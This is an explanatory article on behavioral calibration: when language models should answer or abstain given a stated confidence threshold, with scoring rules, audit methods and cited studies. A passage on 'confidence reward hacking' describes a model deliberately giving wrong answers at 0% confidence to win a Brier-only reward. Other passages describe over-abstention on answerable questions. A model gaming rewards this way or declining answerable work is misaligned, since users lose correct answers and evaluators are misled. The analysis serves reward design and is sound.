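# Behavioral calibration of language models: judging confidence by when a model answers or abstains

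## What does it mean to judge a model's confidence by what it chooses to answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent, specific text that is false, which researchers call hallucination. A false answer does less harm if it is marked as a guess, so it matters how closely a model's confidence tracks its chance of being right. One standard for this, behavioral calibration, requires a model to answer when its chance of being correct exceeds a threshold given in the prompt and to decline otherwise, wherever the threshold is set.

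In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The model's confidence in those dates can be looked for in three places. The first is the probability it assigns to each possible next token as it writes. Someone with access to these probabilities can check whether one date took nearly all of the probability or only a small share. A model has token-level calibration when such probabilities match how often the corresponding outcomes occur. The second is the reply itself, if the user asks for a number. The model might write that its date is 20% likely to be right, which is a verbalized confidence. The third is the decision to give a date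 at all. The prompt allowed an abstention, a reply such as "I don't know", but DeepSeek-V3 did not abstain.

These readings can disagree. Three different dates in three attempts suggest that the token probabilities were spread over many dates. Yet the model answered each time, as it might if asked for Einstein's birthday, which models rarely get wrong. Someone who saw only one of the replies would have had no reason to doubt it.

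### Calibration and its measures

The usual illustration of calibration is a weather forecaster, an example that Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, usually computed over groups of similar forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so a 70% forecast scores 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one.

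Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has no calibration error but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to separate wet days from dry ones. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score reflects this. It is 0.21 for this forecaster, compared with 0 for someone who always predicts the weather correctly and with certainty.

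A language model's confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is correct, just as a weather forecaster gives a probability of rain. But even a calibrated probability does not settle whether the model should have answered. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two extreme cases in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has zero calibration error, although every answer it gives is false. A model that is always right and reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error but never hallucinates. The reported confidence may still help a careful reader, but it does not help one who ignores low-confidence warnings, and in many applications it would be better to withhold the answer.

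### A score that sets the threshold

Judging a model by when it chooses to answer requires a grading scheme with more than two outcomes. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) describes an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and doesn't attempt those on which it is not confident. This description doesn't specify how confident a model should be before it answers, so a model that abstains below 90% confidence and one that abstains below 40% could both fit it.

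Kalai and colleagues propose closing this gap by adding an instruction to the question to answer only if more than *t* confident, and scoring responses so that following the instruction is the best policy. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses an error penalty of *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of *t* = 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, so the scheme becomes ordinary accuracy and a guess can only help.

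The break-even point takes a few lines of algebra. Let *q* be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering earns 1 with probability *q* and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected score is

*q* − (1 − *q*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = [*q*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *q*)*t*]/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Since 1 − *t* is positive, the result has the same sign as *q* − *t*. Answering is therefore better than abstaining, which scores 0, exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. When *q* equals *t*, the two choices are equally good.

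Suppose a model faces four questions, and its best answers have probabilities 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of being correct. The table gives the expected score from answering each question. A negative entry means the model should abstain.

| Probability of being correct (*q*) | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
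| 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| **Total, best choices** | **1.70** | **1.00** | **0.50** |
| **Total, answering everything** | **1.30** | **−1.40** | **−9.50** |

The model should answer three questions at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest, although its knowledge doesn't change. A model can also lose points by being too cautious. If it abstains on every question, it scores 0 in each column, giving up 1.70 points when *t* is 0.5.

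The example also shows why discrimination matters. The four probabilities average about 0.66. A model that could not tell the questions apart might give itself a 66% chance of being correct on each one. Its confidence would match its accuracy on average, like that of the forecaster who says 30% every morning. It would answer every question at *t* = 0.5, scoring 1.30 points, and none at the two higher thresholds, scoring 0.

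A reward for abstaining can create the same incentive. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*. Answering has an expected score of *q* and abstaining has a certain score of *t*, so the model should still answer when *q* is greater than *t*. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty scheme, and preserves the ranking of all outcomes and of all gambles over them. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues use the reward version in their main experiment because the incentive is easier to understand. For example, if abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

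The 2025 text incorrectly lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75. The paper's own formula gives 3, which is also the value in the *Nature* article. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point is two thirds, so a model with a 70% chance of being right would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though it is instructed to abstain.

### The definition

Under this scoring, the same pattern of behavior is best at every threshold, and Kalai and colleagues call it behavioral calibration. Their definition contains a second slip. It has the model say "I don't know" when its probability of being correct is "greater" than the target, which is backwards according to their own break-even calculation. Santosh Vempala, one of the four authors, correctly says in a talk that the model should say "I don't know" when its confidence is below the target (Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*,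 a recording with the same title as the paper).

The original idea is also somewhat broader than a choice between answering and abstaining. The model should give "the most useful response in which it is at least *t* confident". Suppose *t* is 75% and the model is asked for someone's birthday. If it is less than 75% confident of the exact day but 90% confident that the birthday is in autumn, it should say "in autumn". Graders who mark each reply as correct, wrong or abstained cannot easily reward such an answer, so a simple choice between answering and abstaining is more practical to score.

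Kalai and colleagues give two reasons to judge a model's confidence by its choices rather than by the probabilities it states. First, an auditor can check behavioral calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, which requires only the graded replies and no probabilities from the model. Second, explicit probabilities can make for unnatural speech, as when someone says they are 1/365 certain of a birthday.

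Their other reason is that a correct answer to an open question can be phrased in a huge number of ways. Suppose a model puts probability 0.3 on "3 July", 0.25 on "July 3" and 0.2 on "the third of July". It has put 0.75 on a single date, but no one string has more than 0.3, so anyone who reads confidence from the likeliest string will badly underestimate it. Abstention avoids this problem because it is a decision about the date, not its wording. This is a strong argument against treating a string's probability as the model's confidence. It is a weaker argument against verbalized confidence, since a model that writes "75%" after its answer can also be referring to the date, however it phrased it.

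The definition inherits an ambiguity in the word "confidence". Kalai and colleagues describe it as the probability of being correct, but a model's estimate of that probability may be wrong. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of being correct on each of a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. At *t* = 0.75 it answers them all, which is consistent with its estimate but loses 0.6 points per question on average. An audit based on graded answers would fail this model, and that is the right result if behavioral calibration means answering when the actual chance of being correct exceeds the threshold. A failed audit may therefore result from a bad estimate, or from a good estimate that the model did not act on.

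Observing whether a model answers or abstains at every threshold gives a measure of its confidence. A single answer at *t* = 0.75 indicates only that the model, if it follows the rule, puts its chance of being correct above 75%. If it abstains on the same question at *t* = 0.9, its estimate is between 75% and 90%. Testing more thresholds narrows the range.

Without a stated threshold, an abstention is much harder to interpret, because the reader does not know the model's own cut-off. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) locates it for one model, Google's Gemma 27B, which was equally likely to answer or abstain when its separately measured confidence was about 39%. The cut-off varies between models. On SimpleQA with no scoring instructions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of questions and got 16.0% right,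 while the company's older o4-mini left only 2.6% unanswered and got 20.6% right. When they told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% unanswered and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini at 20.2%. Its earlier abstentions had therefore reflected a policy about when to answer as well as a lack of knowledge. That policy was reasonable, because GPT-5-mini would get the questions it had been declining right only about one time in ten, very roughly. Some 62 additional answers per hundred questions added about 6 correct ones.

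In the *Nature* article, a question has an "open rubric" if it makes clear how errors and abstentions count, and a model shows "controllable abstention" if it does well across a range of penalties. In the article's trial of four leading models, abstentions mostly rose with the threshold. Controllable abstention differs slightly from behavioral calibration because it also requires knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the first paper, gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply say "I don't know" when asked a question in the language. That would be the right choice at any demanding threshold, but the model would earn 0 points, fewer than a model that knows Māori.

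### An older rule for a new kind of system

The rule is more than half a century old. C. K. Chow studied when a character-reading machine should decline to classify its input. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule and the resulting relation between errors and rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, summarize the rule for two classes as rejecting when the probability of the likelier class, given the observation, falls below a threshold *t*. The best *t* depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection.

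More recent work usually writes the rule in terms of penalties. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), for instance, the penalty is 1 for an error, *c* for a rejection and 0 for a correct classification, and the classifier should reject when its highest class probability is at most 1 − *c*. Subtracting each penalty from 1 gives a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and 1 − *c* for a rejection. This is the abstention reward with *t* = 1 − *c*, so a rejection penalty of 0.25 is equivalent to a stated threshold of 75%.

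Chow's analysis also contains an early form of an audit. Raising the threshold *t* slightly excludes cases whose probability of error was about 1 − *t*. Adding up these errors over all thresholds gives the error rate from the rejection rate alone, provided that the probabilities are the true ones.

In Chow's setting, the designer sets the threshold and the machine computes the probabilities. A language model can read the threshold in its prompt, but it then has to estimate its own chance of being correct and apply the rule itself. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* about six months before Kalai and colleagues made their proposal. Kalai and colleagues credit them as an exception to the usual practice of leaving penalties out of the instructions. Their prompts stated the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. With 1 point for a correct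 answer and 8 lost for a wrong one, the break-even probability is 8/9, about 89%.

Wu and colleagues divide the task into three skills: answering the question, estimating the chance that the answer is right, and weighing the possible gain against the possible loss. Two outputs they print show how the third skill can fail by itself. Both start from a confidence of 0.95 under the 8-point penalty. In one, the model calculates 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 and concludes that answering is worthwhile. In the other, the model skips the calculation, concludes that the potential loss outweighs the gain, and refuses to answer. A reader who inferred the model's confidence from that refusal would put it below 89%.

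The estimate can also be wrong. Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when it uses the true probabilities, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that this no longer holds when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. A language model always works from estimates, which may be too high on one subject and too low on another. With a single stated threshold, it will then answer too often on the first subject and abstain too often on the second, even if it applies the rule perfectly.

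## Is this a different property from reporting accurate probabilities?

Behavioral calibration and reporting accurate probabilities are different properties, and a model can have either without the other. A model has both if it reports its exact chance of being correct and answers whenever that chance exceeds the threshold. The method for scoring a model's choices can also be converted into a score for its reported probabilities, and those exact reports still score best. But the conversion requires a rule that turns each reported probability into a choice to answer or abstain, and a language model need not follow that rule.

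### From thresholds to a probability score

Suppose a model answers a question and reports a probability *p* that its answer is correct. A program outside the model shows the answer if *p* is greater than a threshold *t* and otherwise replaces it with "I don't know". This is called an external threshold. Under the abstention reward, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. Let *y* be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not, whether or not the program shows it.

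Now draw *t* at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. At thresholds below *p* the program shows the answer, which earns *y*. At thresholds above *p* it abstains, which earns *t*. The average score is

∫₀ᵖ *y* d*t* + ∫ₚ¹ *t* d*t* = *yp* + (1 − *p*²)/2.

If the answer has probability *q* of being correct, *y* is *q* on average, so the expected score is *qp* + (1 − *p*²)/2. Its derivative with respect to *p* is *q* − *p*, which is positive when the report is too low and negative when it is too high. The expected score therefore peaks only at *p* = *q*. A scoring rule is proper if its expected score is highest when the report equals the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

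The peak expected score is (1 + *q*²)/2, and any other report *p* lowers it by (*p* − *q*)²/2. Suppose *q* is 0.8 and the model reports 100%. The program then shows the answer at every threshold, including those between 0.8 and 1, where abstaining would be better. The loss from answering rises steadily from 0 at a threshold of 0.8 to 0.2 at a threshold of 1. The average loss over all thresholds is the area of a triangle with base 0.2 and height 0.2, which is 0.02. If the model reports 50% instead, the program wrongly abstains at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8, and the average loss is 0.045.

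The score also splits into two parts. Since *y* is either 0 or 1, *y*² equals *y*, and rearranging gives

*yp* + (1 − *p*²)/2 = (1 + *y*)/2 − (*p* − *y*)²/2.

The first term, (1 + *y*)/2, depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is the average score of someone who already knows whether the answer is right. That person would show a correct answer for 1 point and abstain on a wrong one for *t* points, which is one half on average. The second term, half the Brier score, is what the program loses on average by relying on *p* instead of knowing the truth.

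In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this result to design a training reward. They rescale the points to run from −1 to 1, so their average is *y* − (*p* − *y*)², or correctness minus the Brier score.

Conversely, a model that chooses correctly at every threshold reveals *q* through its choices, even if it never states a number.

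### Other weightings of the thresholds

Thresholds can be weighted differently. An evaluation for a medical service might give most weight to thresholds above 0.9, and one for a quiz app to much lower thresholds. *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (M. J. Schervish, 1989) gives the general result for probability forecasts.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains the theorem with a decision about an umbrella. If Alice carries it, she loses 1 unit if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. When the probability of rain is *x*, her average loss is 2 − *x* with the umbrella and 4*x* without it, so she should carry it when *x* is above 2/5. Her decision depends only on whether her forecast is above or below 2/5.

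Other decisions have other thresholds, and Alice may not know which ones she will face. She can still score her forecast by averaging its losses over all thresholds, weighting each by how likely it is to come up and how much would be at stake. By Schervish's theorem, the result is always a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if the weight is positive almost everywhere. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event arises this way.

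Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, write the loss at a single threshold *t* in a form that applies directly to language models that answer or abstain. A model loses *t* for showing a wrong answer, 1 − *t* for withholding a correct one, and nothing otherwise. These losses are exactly the amounts by which the program above falls short of someone who knows the truth. The table shows how different weights produce familiar scores.

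| Weight given to threshold *t* | Resulting score | Thresholds that count most |
|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | Brier score | None |
| 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)] | Logarithmic score | Near 0 and 1 |
| 1/(2*t*² − 2*t* + 1)^(3/2) | Spherical score | Near 0.5 |
| Only 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 | A step function, proper but not strictly proper | Those three |

The logarithmic score penalizes extreme overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. Its penalty for a wrong answer is −ln(1 − *p*), which is 4.6 at a reported confidence of 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, while the Brier score is close to 1 in both cases. Wu, Liu and colleagues also derive a reward from the logarithmic weights, but they cut off the thresholds closest to 0 and 1 to keep the reward finite.

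The last row describes most practical tests, which use only a few thresholds. If the thresholds are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, reports of 76% and 89% lead to the same choice at each one, so they always earn the same score. A model whose true probability of being correct is 80% therefore scores no higher by reporting 80% than by reporting 76% or 89%.

Rewarding abstentions is equivalent to penalizing errors at any single threshold, but not once the scores are averaged across thresholds, because converting from the reward to the penalty divides by 1 − *t*. This multiplies the weight of a threshold of 0.9 by 10 and that of 0.99 by 100. Averaging the penalty scheme with equal weights gives *p* points for a correct answer and *p* + ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this the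 "Brier-log hybrid". The best report is *q* under both versions, but a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points under the hybrid, whereas the reward version never gives a score below 0.

Strictly proper scores agree on the best report, but they can disagree about which of two inaccurate reports is better. When *q* is 0.8, a report of 100% has a smaller Brier loss than a report of 50%, as the triangles above show. The logarithmic score reverses this order, because a wrong answer reported at 100% receives an infinite loss. Scores can rank the two reports differently because the reports lead to bad choices at different thresholds. The report of 100% does so only above 0.8, and the report of 50% only between 0.5 and 0.8, so the second is better for a user who needs 90% reliability. Ehm and colleagues show that one forecaster is at least as good as another under every proper score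 only when it does at least as well at every threshold.

### Why the correctness term matters

Levinstein's account assumes that a person's forecast does not affect the event, just as predicting rain does not make it rain. A language model, however, chooses the answer whose correctness it is predicting, and it can choose one that is sure to be wrong.

Any reward based on the Brier score alone can favor wrong answers. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If it gives that answer and reports 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it gives an absurd answer and reports 0%, its Brier score is a perfect 0. Both reports are accurate, but the model gets a better score by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking".

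The averaged threshold score doesn't have this flaw, since its best expected value, (1 + *q*²)/2, rises with *q*. It is 0.68 for the honest attempt and 0.5 for the deliberate error. But this depends on the relative weights of correctness and the Brier score. If the Brier score counted twice as much relative to correctness, the reward would be *y* − 2(*p* − *y*)², and an honest report would earn *q*(2*q* − 1) on average. That is negative for every *q* between 0 and one half, so on those questions a deliberate error at 0% confidence, which earns 0, would score higher.

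Tan and colleagues prove that threshold weightings avoid the problem in general. They consider schemes that give one reward for a correct answer and another for a wrong one, both depending on the reported confidence. Suppose the rewards come from averaging the penalty scheme over thresholds, with continuous, non-negative weights that keep the reward for a correct answer finite. Then an honest report is optimal, and a better chance of being correct never lowers the expected reward. If the weights are positive everywhere, an honest report is the only optimum and a better chance always raises the expected reward. They also prove a converse for smooth schemes whose reward rises with confidence for correct answers and falls for wrong ones. If honesty is optimal and a better chance never lowers the expected reward, such a scheme must be a threshold average plus two constants, with the constant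 for correct answers at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

The threshold score is therefore equivalent to a reward for accurate probabilities plus a reward for correct answers. Scoring the probabilities alone leaves out correct answers, which are part of what the choices are meant to achieve.

### What the equivalence assumes

The derivation's first assumption is that the choice to answer or abstain is computed from the reported probability. Wu, Liu and colleagues guarantee this by using an external threshold to make the choice. They adopted this approach after training a model to respond to thresholds in its prompt and finding that its refusals changed little with *t*. Kalai and colleagues define behavioral calibration in terms of the model's own choices, which can be inconsistent with the probability it reports.

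In the earlier example, the best answers to the four questions have probabilities 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of being correct. A model could report all four probabilities exactly but still answer every question, whatever the threshold. At *t* = 0.9, it would lose 9.50 points in total.

Now imagine a model that makes the best choice at every threshold, and so earns the best possible total, but always says "99%" when asked for its confidence. Its expected Brier score on the four questions is 0.33, about twice the 0.16 of accurate reports and worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying "50%" every time. Users can ignore the first model's willingness to answer and apply a threshold to the probabilities it reports, but with the second model they should ignore the reported confidence and state the threshold they want.

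The derivation also assumes that the reported probability refers to the answer the model gives. Researchers often ask for the two in separate prompts, and the answer can change between them. Suppose a model asked for someone's birthday replies "3 July" and reports 70% confidence. In another prompt, with a stated threshold of 0.5, it answers "15 June". The 70% may be accurate for 3 July, and it is above the threshold. But only one date can be right, so 15 June has at most a 30% chance, and answering loses at least 0.4 points on average under the penalty scheme. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that comparisons between small open models' choices and their self-assessments depended on how the analysis treated answers that changed between prompts.

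The last assumption is that stating the threshold does not change the model's belief. The average over thresholds uses the same *p* at every threshold, but a warning that errors are heavily penalized might make a model more doubtful or more careful. Suppose that at *t* = 0.75 a model does a quick calculation, puts its chance of being correct at 70%, and abstains. At *t* = 0.9 it checks the calculation, raises its estimate to 95%, and answers. Each choice follows the rule given the model's belief at the time, but no single value of *p* could produce both, because 70% is too low to answer at 0.9 and 95% is too high to abstain at 0.75.

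If a model follows the rule and its beliefs stay fixed, it will not decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Moon uses this to test whether models follow the rule, but notes that a model could also fail because the stated threshold changed its belief. Passing also proves little, because a model that always abstains or always answers will pass.

### Calibration and discrimination

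Even when all three assumptions hold, calibrated reports do not guarantee useful choices. The table compares four ways of reporting confidence on 100 questions, of which a model would get 60 right and 40 wrong. An external threshold on the reported confidence determines whether the model answers or abstains. Scores are in points per question under the penalty scheme.

| Confidence on the 60 known / 40 unknown questions | Calibration error | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
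|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% / 10% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% / 95% | 0.39 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |

The models in the first two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones. At *t* = 0.75, the second model gives its 60 correct answers and withholds the rest, while the first abstains on every question.

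The models in the last two rows give very inaccurate numbers, but they always give known questions higher confidence than unknown ones. Someone with a set of graded answers could fix either model by relabelling its numbers, for instance by reading 40% as 100% and 10% as 0%. Its scores would then match those in the second row. The first model gives every question the same number, so relabelling can't help it.

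The Brier score penalizes both kinds of failure. It is 0.24 for the first model and 0 for the second. Under the abstention reward, their average scores over all thresholds are 0.68 and 0.80, a gap of 0.12, which is half the difference between their Brier scores. In general, a calibrated model's average score under this reward is (1 + *m*)/2, where *m* is the mean of its squared reports. That mean equals the square of the model's overall accuracy plus the variance of its reports, so among calibrated models with equal accuracy, the one whose reports vary most scores highest.

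The first model is also behaviorally calibrated, in a limited sense. If it cannot tell the questions apart, 60% is its best available estimate, so abstaining at 0.75 is the right choice. Ehm and colleagues describe a similar pair of forecasters. One always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, and the other also uses some information about the particular case. Both make the best possible use of the information they have, but the second does at least as well at every threshold. A "true" probability of being correct is always relative to some information, and a model that follows the rule perfectly can still be of little use if it has too little information about its own errors.

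### The model's belief and its actual chance of being right

Moon calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when the probability it assigns to being correct exceeds *t*, even if that probability is far from the true one.

Suppose a model estimates that it has a 30% chance of being correct on each question in a group where its real chance is 80%. At *t* = 0.5 it abstains, which is compliant but gives up an average of 0.6 points per question under the penalty scheme. A second model correctly estimates its chance at 80% and abstains anyway. Both models give the same replies and lose the same points, but the first needs better estimates, while the second needs to act on the ones it has. Telling them apart requires evidence about each model's estimates besides its choice to abstain.

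Two errors can also cancel. A model might overestimate its chance of being correct by 15 percentage points, but answer only when its estimate exceeds the threshold by at least 15 points. Its choices would be right even though its estimate is inaccurate and it isn't following the stated rule. An audit of its replies wouldn't reveal either error, and neither would matter to someone who only needs good choices at the tested thresholds. But if further training corrected the inflated estimates and left the extra caution in place, the model would start to abstain too often.

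Kalai and colleagues describe two extreme models that both report 0% confidence, although one is always wrong and the other is always right. With an external threshold above 0, both abstain on every question, so their abstentions alone don't reveal which model is accurate. The first loses nothing by abstaining, since all its answers would have been wrong, while the second loses a full point per question.

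Moon describes a less extreme case in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When told to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the model declined 483 of 500 factual questions at *t* = 0.5. When Moon told it never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right. Because 32% is below *t*, a model that could not tell its correct answers from its wrong ones would be right to decline them all.

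The models in this experiment did have some ability to distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Moon also measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct, and used graded answers to convert it into a calibrated probability. Across the 12 model versions in the main test, applying an external threshold of 0.5 to this probability gave answers to 46% of the 500 questions on average, and 71% of those answers were correct. The models' near-total abstention was therefore more cautious than their own signals justified. They may still have followed the rule but assigned almost every answer a less than 50% chance of being right, or they may equally have output "I abstain" because the prompt offered those words, without using any estimate.

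## How can it be measured from answers and abstentions?

An auditor can test behavioral calibration by asking a model the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds and grading its replies. The auditor needs several measures because each misses some kinds of failure. For example, a model that can answer nearly every question correctly can score well at every threshold even if the thresholds have no effect on when it abstains.

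### The audit, step by step

The auditor starts with questions that have known, short answers and chooses a few thresholds *t*. Kalai and colleagues used 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The model gets each question once per threshold, in separate conversations, with a rule that differs only in the value of *t*. At 0.75, Moon instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and tells it that an abstention counts as 75% correct. In RiskEval, the test from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state only the error penalty *L*. The model then has to work out the threshold, *L*/(1 + *L*), so it may fail because of an arithmetic mistake.

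At *t* = 0, the model is instead told never to abstain and to make its best guess if unsure. These forced answers show what the model could have said on the questions it declined at higher thresholds. Without them, an auditor cannot distinguish a model that withheld 20 wrong answers from one that withheld 20 right ones.

A grader, usually another language model given the reference answer, then marks each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. The marks form a grid with one row for each question and one column for each threshold.

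If developers trained a model to follow thresholds, the audit should include thresholds not used in training, since the model could have learned a separate behavior for each training threshold. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a model at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and ran their main tests at 0.65 and 0.85.

### Score and accuracy at a single threshold

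Suppose a model faces 100 questions at *t* = 0.75, where each error loses 3 points. It has a 95% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on another 30, and 20% on the last 20. It should answer only the 50 questions with a 95% chance. The table compares the expected results of this choice and four others.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy on withheld questions | Score |
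|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 at 95% | 50% | 95% | 44% | 40 |
| Those 50 and the 30 at 60% | 80% | 82% | 20% | 22 |
| Only 40 of the 50 at 95% | 40% | 95% | 53% | 32 |
| All 100 | 100% | 69.5% | – | −22 |
| None | 0% | – | 69.5% | 0 |

The score is the number of correct answers minus *L* times the number of wrong ones. Always abstaining scores 0, so a model with a negative score would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues treat a negative score as a sign of overconfidence.

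Another test is whether selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that the model gets right, exceeds *t*. Wu, Liu and colleagues include this among their conditions for behavioral calibration. If *t* is 75%, any model that answers only when its chance of being right is above 75% will pass, because the average of those chances is also above 75%.

But a model can pass this test while answering questions it should skip. The model that answers 80 questions gets 65.5 right on average, or 82%. It loses 43.5 points for its 14.5 errors and scores 22, compared with 40 for answering only the first 50. The extra 30 questions add 18 correct answers and 12 errors, a net loss of 18 points. The test does not detect this loss because the model's high accuracy on the first 50 questions raises its overall accuracy.

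A formula that both Terven and colleagues and Moon use, here rescaled to the penalty scheme, explains why the test is so weak:

score per question = coverage × (selective accuracy − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The model that answers 80 questions scores 0.8 × (0.819 − 0.75)/0.25, or 0.22. If a model answers any questions, its score is positive exactly when its selective accuracy is above *t*. Comparing selective accuracy with *t* therefore tests whether the model does better than always abstaining, which scores 0. This is a much lower standard than making the best choices about when to answer.

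Wu, Liu and colleagues add a condition to catch excessive caution. When a model is forced to answer the questions it withheld, its accuracy on them should be below *t*. This condition has the same weakness, since it is also an average. The model that withholds 10 of its best questions gives up 8 points but still passes, because it would have been right on only 53% of everything it withheld. Even the model that answers nothing passes at *t* = 0.75, because its forced accuracy is 69.5%, though it would fail at *t* = 0.5.

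Another limitation is that the score mixes knowledge with judgment. A model that is right 95% of the time can answer every question, whatever the threshold, and still score 0.80 per question at *t* = 0.75. That is twice the score of the model in the table that makes the best choices about when to answer.

Forced answers set an upper limit on the score. Someone who already knew which answers were right would show only those and score 69.5 in the example at any threshold. Moon reports this limit as "perfect selection". We should not expect a model to reach it, since even the best choices based on its chance of being right on each question score only 40 here. The auditor cannot calculate the 40 from the grid, which contains only outcomes and not those chances.

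Published scores also use different scales. Terven and colleagues give 1 − *t* points for a correct answer and subtract *t* for a wrong one, while Wang and colleagues divide the penalty score by 1 + *L*. Both produce the same scale, with a maximum score of 1 − *t*, or 0.1 at a threshold of 0.9. In one of Moon's comparisons at that threshold, the gap between two methods is 0.006 on the abstention-reward scale and 0.063 on the penalty scale. A difference at a high threshold may therefore look negligible only because of the choice of scale.

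### What should change as the threshold rises

If the model's beliefs do not depend on the threshold, its coverage should fall or stay level as *t* rises. Level coverage can be correct. In the example, the best choice is to answer the same 50 questions at every threshold from 0.6 up to 0.95, because no question has a probability in between.

A model can lower its coverage by the right amount as the threshold *t* rises and still abstain on the wrong questions. Suppose it answers 80 questions at *t* = 0.5 and 50 at *t* = 0.75, the ideal number in each case. It should have dropped the 30 questions it had a 60% chance of getting right. If it instead drops 30 of the questions it is most likely to get right, its selective accuracy at 0.75 is 74% and it scores −2 instead of 40.

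A more sensitive test is to measure a model's accuracy on the questions it answers at one threshold but abstains from at a higher one. If the model follows the rule and its estimates are accurate, its chance of being right on each of these questions lies between the two thresholds, so its accuracy on the group should too. Suppose the model that answers 80 questions at 0.75 answers only its best 50 at 0.9. Its accuracy on the other 30 should be between 75% and 90%. If it is only 60%, the model answered some questions at 0.75 that it should have abstained from, which can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 82%.

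Item-level monotonicity is measured separately for each row of the grid. Moon reports the share of questions with at least one reversal, where the model declines at one threshold but answers at a higher one. This share can be large even when coverage is the same at every threshold. For example, a model might decline one set of 20 questions at 0.5 and a different set of 20 at 0.9.

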